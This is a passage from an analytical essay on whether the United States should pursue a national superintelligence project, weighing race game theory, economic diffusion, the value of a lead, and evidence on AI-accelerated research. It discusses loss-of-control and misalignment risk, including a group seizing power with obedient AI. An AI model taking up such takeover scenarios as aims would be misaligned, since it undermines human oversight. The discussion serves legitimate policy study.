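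Katzke and Futerman also give a numerical example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse their choice. Restraint could therefore make sense even if inspectors might miss some violations.

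Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to look different from civilian AI. The second expectation is doubtful, because companies sell each generation of models while they work on the next, often using the same kinds of chips and buildings for both. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

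A state's own choices also affect how far it can trust its rival. Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. If neither country is fully racing yet, an American national project could persuade Chinese leaders that restraint is pointless, and so start the race it was built to win.

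### What changes the incentives

Formal models support the idea of a trust dilemma only under some conditions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk exceeds the benefit, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

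*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Destabilising new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of a first strike make the situation worse. Cooperation becomes plausible only when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

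How large the risk must be is clearest in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their model doesn't always favour one. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. (Because a pausing state can still win, "pausing" in the model is closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban.)

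In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about the technology, the predicted outcome depends on how much worse losing control is than losing the race. If that gap is less than 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing, the formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome. If it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times that difference, the states face a trust dilemma. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. When one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to catch up.

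These figures are a problem for *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded state regards domination by a rival as being as bad as human extinction. This puts the extra harm from losing control at zero on Roussel and colleagues' scale, so two equal states would race. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the model leaves out war, and that the risk of war might deter a state that loss of control doesn't. But their conclusion then relies heavily on rivals being willing to attack.

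*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time, though the model might also apply to the United States and China. The danger grows as the more advanced company moves further beyond what safety research can handle. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. If the risk is high, restraint is the only one, and in between either can occur. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint, because the companies don't have to wait as long for it to catch up.

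### Leaders who want to win alone

In all these models, each player has a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a governing party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interests. A leader might also value sole dominance more than the citizens do. If racing alone is worth 3 to the citizens but 5 to the president, the country faces a trust dilemma while its government acts as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. The concentration of power makes this worse, because an ambitious leader might want the unchecked authority that citizens fear.

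One reply is that such a leader also has much to lose. An AI system beyond human control would take power from the president as well as the voters, and a nuclear war could leave little to govern. This should lower the 5, but only if the leader believes these dangers are real. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he doesn't see winning itself as dangerous.

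Inspection could restrain even a leader who isn't worried. Suppose a state gets a benefit of 4 throughout if it keeps the agreement. If it cheats, it gets 5 until its rival finds out and starts racing too, and 2 from then on. Cheating leaves it better off only if it stays hidden for more than two thirds of the period, so inspection that would expose it sooner removes the incentive. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect when companies can temporarily conceal their latest systems. Longer concealment lets a cheater build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

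The calculation fails if the cheater can gain a decisive advantage before its rival notices, which is why Aschenbrenner distrusts treaties. The secrecy he wants for the American project would also give Chinese leaders more reason to fear that the United States could gain such an advantage before they noticed.

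## The case that economic spread matters more than being first

Some writers see advanced AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which keeps improving for decades and has uses in almost every industry. On this view, the country that uses AI most widely gains the most, even if another country built it first. These writers reject Aschenbrenner's belief that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others, which Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument.

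Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AGI would not be a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive advantage simply by existing. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works on AGI at RAND, an American research organisation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. A state that has a working atomic bomb can put it to its one use, but somebody would have to apply AGI to each of its thousands of uses.

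They still want the government to spend heavily on AGI, but through a public, civilian-led programme modelled on Apollo. The programme would pay for AI education, power stations and safety research, and send advisers to help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices brought new methods to American farmers.

Chessen and Martell also think a secret military project could slow adoption, because people avoid technologies they don't trust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but suffered from its association with nuclear weapons. Nuclear plants also became very expensive, so distrust only partly explains nuclear power's slow adoption. But if they are even partly right, a national project could reach AGI sooner but delay its benefits to the country.

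### What earlier technologies did for great powers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical argument in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024) and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that great powers rise more through diffusion, the spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, than by nearly monopolising innovation in a few leading industries. The second explanation is an older theory, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes from the political scientist Daniel Drezner.

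Electricity shows why diffusion takes so long. Factories once ran on a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, so they gained little. As Ding and Allan Dafoe explain in *Engines of Power* (2021), the main gains came only after factories gave each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines to suit the flow of work instead of the position of a shaft. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American manufacturers did not see most of the benefit until the 1920s.

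The rivalry between the United States and Japan is a better test of whether diffusion decides which country leads. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors. If leading industries decided which country led, Japan had a good chance of overtaking the United States, but it never did. According to a *Book Review* (2025) of Ding's work, the American advantage was that companies in many industries adopted computers. Ding gives much of the credit to universities, which trained so many computer scientists and software engineers that ordinary companies could hire them.

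Japan also suffered a stock market and property crash in the early 1990s, so computers can't be the whole explanation. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was asking how technology would have brought Britain economic leadership if technology was the main cause, and that he was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise.

A more serious difficulty is that in Ding's cases, people had to do all the work of adoption. Unlike an electric motor, AGI could plan the new factory layout, write the software and train the staff, and with good enough robots it could also move the machines. Adoption, which took forty years with electricity, might then take only a few.

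Some delays would remain, however capable the AI was. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI would need many complementary innovations before it raised productivity across industries. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* mentions more mundane obstacles, such as deciding who is liable for an AI system's mistakes and building enough data centres to run it across an economy. AI could draft a liability law quickly, but a legislature would still have to pass it.

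Even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they are put into practice, according to Rendall and colleagues, who cite Paul Scharre's chapter "The AGI moment" in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), edited by Hal Brands. For a new aircraft or missile, the Modern War Institute at West Point says, this means rebuilding assembly lines and finding raw materials. It also means hiring skilled workers, because general-purpose robots are clumsy at much of the work.

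These delays reduce the value of being first only if rivals catch up in the meantime. If every country needs five years to turn designs into products, the country that starts two years early also finishes two years early. Mark Leonard, another contributor to Brands's collection, expects rivals to catch up because AI will become a commodity. Alnajar, who reviewed the book, notes that Brands makes stability depend on American advantage but also writes that first movers are eventually overtaken.

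China's government seems to care more about diffusion than about reaching AGI first. A Federation of American Scientists (2026) panel contrasted American companies' emphasis on frontier breakthroughs with China's "AI Plus" strategy, which aims to spread AI through existing industries. If Ding is right, an American project could reach AGI first and still fall behind economically.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

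Widespread use of AI could also make one country dominant. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, distinguish people who expect the first superintelligence to bring overwhelming superiority from people who expect AI to replace much human work without upsetting the balance of power. Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) fits neither view. He suggests that replacing human work could by itself upset the balance of power, without any attack on another country.

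Today a rich country can't quickly turn its wealth into more workers, because people take about twenty years to grow up. If AI and robots could do every job, the country could spend its output on more of them, they would produce more output to spend, and growth would keep accelerating. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so larger economies grow faster.

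Suppose one isolated economy has an output of 2 and grows at 10%, while another has an output of 1 and grows at 5%, and each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After eight years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one instead of twice. The larger economy's output would become infinite in year ten, so no real country could grow this way for long. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

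### An illustration with constant growth

Growth doesn't have to accelerate for one country to become dominant. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that a state produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share, and wants to reach 90%. Its output must rise from one third of everyone else's to nine times as much, a 27-fold increase in the ratio. If the state grows at rate *g* and the rest of the world at rate *r*, reaching 90% takes ln 27 ÷ ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)) years.

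The last row of the table uses a more conventional estimate. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, found that AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, which would raise ordinary growth of 3% to 6.8%.

| The state's annual growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach 90% | Growth in the state's own output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 3% | 22 | 51-fold |
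| 100% | 3% | 5 | 31-fold |
| 20% | 10% | 38 | about 1,000-fold |
| 100% | 50% | 11 | about 2,800-fold |
| 6.8% | 3% | 91 | about 400-fold |

At 20% a year, an economy doubles in just under four years. China grew at about half that rate during its three fastest decades. The state would have to double its factories, machines and power stations at the same pace, which probably requires robots to do most of the construction. If output doubled every year, the state would have to build as much each year as already exists. Davidson estimates that physical capital could double in about a year after AGI, and the five-year path requires that estimate to be right from the start.

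This growth would also require enormous amounts of electricity. SCSP (2025), an American think tank that studies technological competition, reports that the United States generated about 4,439 terawatt-hours in 2022 and China about 8,950. If electricity use grew in line with output, American generation would reach about 25 times China's 2022 level on the 22-year path and about 16 times on the five-year path. Five years is less time than it often takes to build one nuclear power station. More efficient machines would reduce these figures, but probably not enough to make it easy to build the necessary capacity. Chessen and Martell note that China has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States, so the country best placed to grow this way may not be the one with the best AI.

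Imports could not supply most of the materials, because once the state produces 90% of world output, everyone else together produces only a ninth as much. Even if other countries sold it everything they made, it would need its own mines, recycling or substitutes. New mines often take more than a decade to open, so the state would have time to open them on the 22-year path but would mostly have to use existing ones on the five-year path.

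The assumption about trade matters most. The 3% growth rate for other countries assumes they get little benefit from the leader's AI, either by using it or by buying the machines it designs. If they grow at 10% instead, the 22-year path takes 38 years and the leader's economy has to grow about a thousandfold. It might run out of land, materials or useful inventions long before then.

The slower paths leave more room for caution. If the leader fell back to 3% growth for six months, it would reach 90% six months later than it otherwise would, as long as nobody else grew faster during the pause. That delay is minor on a 22-year path and about a tenth of the total on a five-year one. A project aiming for economic dominance might have less to lose by pausing than one that expects a few months' lead to decide a war.

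### Keeping the gains at home

In Davidson's model, a country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the rest if everyone has the same technology and the others trade with one another, because their combined economy is larger and grows faster. The country would first have to produce more than half of world output. Forethought finds it plausible that a country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.) Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

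Britain's rise suggests that a general-purpose technology can move a country towards a decisive advantage. Steam power spread slowly and had many uses, as Ding's theory requires, but it still made Britain far stronger than most other countries. Britain did not dominate the world completely, and other countries eventually industrialised too. To gain a decisive advantage, a modern leader would have to prevent other countries from catching up, or grow so fast that it no longer mattered if they adopted the technology too.

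A leader might cut off trade to keep its technology from spreading, but no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised suppliers in several countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If the leader's economy then doubled every year, it would recover in under two years. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

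Stopping the spread of technology would be harder. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory. Those robots would build more robots, and much of the new industry would grow up in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and accept a smaller economy in exchange for a larger share of world output.

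Davidson therefore tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to do this, by extending export controls against authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also do it, using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would be easier once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would know the secrets.

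Ding and Davidson disagree less than they seem to, since the advantage Ding describes comes from spreading AI at home and the one Davidson describes comes from stopping it from spreading abroad. A government that wanted both would have to put AI in millions of American workplaces while keeping it from foreign customers. A national project would make export restrictions easier to enforce, but Chessen and Martell's worry about secrecy and trust would apply to spreading AI at home.

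If one country got far ahead, it might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would keep that share even after other countries copied its technology.

### A model of growing and shrinking leads

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when an economic lead would grow and when it would shrink. The model's two blocs, a leader and a follower, differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which improves the AI through experience and brings in income to pay for more hardware. Imitation and slow investment work against the leader.

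Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions and looked for runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, between 40% and 60% of the runs met both conditions, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment adjusted. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose to try, so they aren't probabilities.

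The model's results give more support to the emphasis on the frontier. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, better AI sped up further AI progress. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached permanent dominance without that feedback, mostly because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. Those runs took a median of about 14.5 years, compared with about 10 for an intelligence explosion, and the follower could usually prevent dominance by slowing the leader down. Wide adoption of AI was therefore rarely enough by itself to produce dominance.

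The main simulations assume that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that companies can rely on it and that nobody loses control of it. They also measure income, not military power. The 2023 version of *Engines of Power* argues that general-purpose technologies change armed forces only after a delay and favour countries with a strong industrial base.

### From faster coding to more software

The gain in output from wide use of AI also depends on how much of each job AI does. Software is a good illustration because programmers need no new factories to use AI. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the work of making a program, and that AI makes coding four times as fast. The whole job then takes 70% as long, so output rises by about 43%. Even instant coding would raise output by only about 67%, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

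Supporters of the diffusion view can treat a gap like this as another case of the electric motor problem. AI speeds up one task, but people still have to decide what to build, check the code and find customers. Supporters of racing can reply that this human work causes the delay, so AI that also did those tasks would remove the delay.

If AI did all of the work four times as fast, output would quadruple, provided customers wanted that much software. The two camps could accept every figure in this example and still disagree about how soon AI will do the other 60%.

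## How large a lead the project would have and how long it would last

How soon AI can do the remaining parts of a job matters most when the job is AI research. A developer whose AI speeds up the developer's research gets further ahead of rivals whose AI can't yet do the same. A national project would pool the country's chips and researchers to try to be ahead when this happens, and would guard the results to try to stay ahead.

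### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI research speeds up fivefold once a developer's models reach some threshold, and a rival is six months behind. In the six months before the rival crosses the threshold too, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. Theft and caution both reduce this figure.

| What happens after the leader crosses | Months of fast research before the rival crosses | Equivalent months at the old pace |
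|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing interrupts the leader | 6 | 30 |
| The rival steals the threshold model after four months | 4 | 20 |
| The leader spends three months on safety | 3 | 15 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |

In the theft rows, the rival gets the model that first crossed the threshold and uses it to speed up its own research. If the rival gets the leader's newest model instead, the gap between their models closes on the day of the theft.

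A three-month pause leaves the leader with the same 15 months whether it comes just before the threshold or just after. A later pause is more useful, because researchers can study more capable models and get help from them. If AI speeds up safety research fivefold as well, three months of research would achieve as much as 15 months at the old pace. But the philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI that improves AI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them.

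Real progress wouldn't jump fivefold all at once. Ord's paper focuses on the generation time, his term for how long AI takes to complete one loop of helping to build better AI. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds. Improving pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades.

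Ord describes a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. If a rival starts six months after the leader, then three and a quarter years after the leader's start, the leader's computers are twice as fast as the rival's. About eight months later they are eight times as fast, although the rival is still six months behind.

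In that model the doublings become infinitely fast after four years. Ord thinks this is very unlikely in reality, because some steps will always take a minimum time. He considers it plausible that growth would become steadily exponential once the generation time stops falling, at a much higher rate than before. The leader would then stay ahead by a constant ratio. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival. At five times that growth rate, a six-month lead makes it 5.7 times as capable.

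Growth would eventually slow as AI approached some ceiling, such as the limits of current chips or available training data. A rival facing the same ceiling would then catch up. A lead from an intelligence explosion may therefore be temporary, unless the leader uses it to stop the rival or secure some other lasting advantage.

### Whether merging developers would lengthen the lead

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the effects of centralisation. They use "centralisation" to mean that only one project does pre-training, because the government has either merged the developers or shut down all but the leader.

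A single project could use all the chips that several companies now divide among themselves. If this gave the United States a longer lead, the project could slow down later, as Aschenbrenner wants, with less risk of losing that lead.

Merging three equal companies would make research less than three times as fast as at one of them alone. In the growth models that Ord reviews, research output rises with the number of researchers raised to a power, usually below one, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If the power were 0.5, tripling the number of researchers would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

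China might also respond by centralising its own developers, and Davidson and Hadshar think it could do so faster and more efficiently. Suppose the American leader is 12 months from the threshold and China is 18 months away. If a merger makes American research 1.5 times as fast and China does nothing, the United States gets there in eight months and its lead grows from six months to ten. If China speeds up just as much, it arrives in 12 months and the lead falls to four. The gap in research is unchanged, but the American project has two months less in which it could pause than if neither country had centralised. If disruption from the merger also delayed the American project by three months, the lead would be one month.

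There is a serious possibility that centralising AI development would disrupt it. Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and probably less innovative. One commenter on their essay added that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed training runs, and that the best-run of several competing companies would probably make them better than a lone government project. Another said that nuclear fusion researchers tried many designs in the 1960s, but that progress became very slow once supporters of large doughnut-shaped reactors called tokamaks won most of the public money. A third replied that fusion may have needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty might have caused the centralisation rather than the other way round.

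Davidson and Hadshar would rather not have bureaucracy slow the project down, because it would also make the project less competent at reducing risk. Some readers who fear loss of control would still welcome a slowdown. Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that a longer lead would necessarily make the project more cautious. If politicians created it to beat China, its leaders might find it harder to pause even when their lead was long enough to allow it.

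### One target or several

Merging AI companies into one project would leave spies with fewer security systems to attack, and the merged project could use the government's best protection. But the Chinese government would also learn from the merger how much the US government values AGI, and might launch more serious attacks sooner. A single project might also be large. Davidson and Hadshar imagine three companies of 100 people each merging into a crash programme of 1,000 people, any of whom might leak or spy.

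One reader replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose an attack on a single project has a 50% chance of success. With three projects, attackers might have to divide their effort, which lowers the chance against each to 33%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance against each fell to about 21%.

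The attempts would not be fully independent, since the companies share some suppliers and one weakness might expose them all. Hadshar and Davidson answered that whether security is good enough matters more than how it compares with a single project's. They expected the government to be able to provide Security Level 4, and perhaps 5, to two to five projects. These are the top two levels on RAND's security scale. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 their highest-priority ones.

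Another reader thought Hadshar and Davidson should compare projects at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. A merged project might be a more attractive target because it would have better models sooner, but that is an effect of speed. The reader argued that at equal capability, China would have the same reason to steal the model and would face better defences. Hadshar and Davidson replied that a merger would still make China try harder, by convincing its leaders that AGI was decisive and that the United States was trying to dominate.

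### More projects and more risky attempts

The most substantial objection concerns misalignment more than China. One reader compared building each advanced AI system to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AI. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the world should draw as few balls as possible. If each project carries a 5% risk, five independent projects together carry a risk of about 23%.

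Davidson replied that one good project might save the rest by finding an alignment method and sharing it, or by producing experiments that convinced everyone that standard training was dangerous. The reader doubted that companies would hand valuable methods to competitors. They disagree largely about whether attack is easier than defence. Extra attempts may do more good than harm if an aligned system can protect the world from a misaligned one built three months later, but otherwise each one adds to the danger. Davidson and Hadshar granted that the balance might reverse with superhuman AI that can design new weapons of mass destruction.

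They conclude that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. Their best guess is that it would be net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, while competition with China would cancel most of its benefits. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and a reader who puts it much higher could reasonably reach a different conclusion. They say they would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation couldn't restrain a race between American companies. One of them later wrote, after becoming more worried about such races, that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

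They also suggest two ways to keep one American developer from getting far ahead of the others without merging them. The government could make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Or a single public project could do only pre-training and safety testing, and let more than five companies adapt and sell its models.

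### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is a rough guide to December 2026, since it covers a period before the recent acceleration and compares only released models. If American research now moves at twice its old pace and Chinese research does not, a seven-month lead represents 14 months of progress at the old pace. If Chinese developers use AI to speed up their research as much, the acceleration gives American developers no additional advantage.

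Chinese developers can narrow the gap without stealing weights by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

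Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation requires a model's outputs, so a national project could largely prevent it by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then give up the wide use that Ding and others think brings economic strength. If Chinese developers would have caught up without distillation, the project would give up that use and gain little.

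Protecting the weights is a separate problem, which the leading companies have not finished solving. Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would move the start from November to January to improve both security and alignment. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (80,000 Hours) reports that the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time its models double the pace of its research, which, on some readings of the evidence, they have already done.

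Delays like these use up a lead. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". At twice the old pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a three-month delay used to.

### Whether AI research is accelerating

The fivefold speed-up was an assumption, and the closest look inside a developer suggests that the true figure so far is about two. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A six-month lead would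 be worth about eight months of progress at the earlier pace if the figure were 1.3, and 18 months if it were 3.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI's help with research explains about 80% of the current acceleration. So the speed-up did not come from a sudden increase in computing power, which is the main thing a merger would supply.

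METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as in an earlier period, but other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure is 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. The index behind the estimate also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code much faster may still wait days for an experiment to finish, so research may speed up by less than coding does.

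OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

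This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. The company attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated ideas and spare computing power at once. If so, the rapid fall could end once those are used up.

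The shape of the curve may also partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the company changed how its models divide text into units without correcting for it. Ord also suspects a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts there is one. But no model can predict text perfectly, so as loss approaches its unknown minimum, small improvements may represent larger gains in ability.

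Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress once without making the next advance easier to find.

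Evidence from real work is less impressive. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. In an earlier METR experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best models sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend per attempt, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. When people did the work, each percentage point had cost roughly $2,500 in labour. The models tested were older, so the result is weak evidence about what Anthropic's unreleased ones can do.

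Ord shows why nobody could tell how far the acceleration will go, even from a year or two of perfect measurements. If some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would infer that it was heading for infinity. If that pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite. To know whether acceleration will continue, a project would need to know whether its generation time is still falling, and Ord suggests that governments could require developers to report their generation times.

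### Why a state could misjudge its lead

Even a developer with all its own data can be slow to notice that its progress has accelerated. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In August the company reported that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed it in July. By the start of November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had.

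Outsiders know much less, because they often can't use a company's most capable models. METR's analysis included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

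Comparing released models can lead a government to overestimate or underestimate its lead. Suppose Chinese public models are seven months behind American ones, and American developers keep their best models private for four months. The real gap is ten months if Chinese developers release their best models after one month, but only five months if they hold them back for six. In the second case, an American project relying on the seven-month public gap might believe it had time for a six-month pause, but it would finish the pause a month behind.

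Different measures can even rank rivals in opposite orders. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. If rivals had built GPT-4.5 and o3, a state that judged them by loss alone would have put the developer of GPT-4.5 ahead.

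A national project would at least have full access to its own country's models. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its public report because Anthropic redacted it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. The project's officials could read those details, but they would still have to estimate China's progress from its published models and from spying. If China responded by concentrating its own work and stopped publishing, the American government would know less about the size of its lead at the same time as each month of that lead became more valuable.

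## Whether an AI lead could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent

A government that knew exactly how far ahead it was in AI would still have to turn that lead into power over rivals with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation is the hardest test of a decisive strategic advantage, because a state can retaliate after losing on every other measure. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear missiles allow even the losing side to destroy the winner's cities.

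The political scientist James Fearon builds on this point in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House with RAND, 2025). He compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and skill decide the result, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome, which helps to explain why the United States has not been able to make North Korea disarm.

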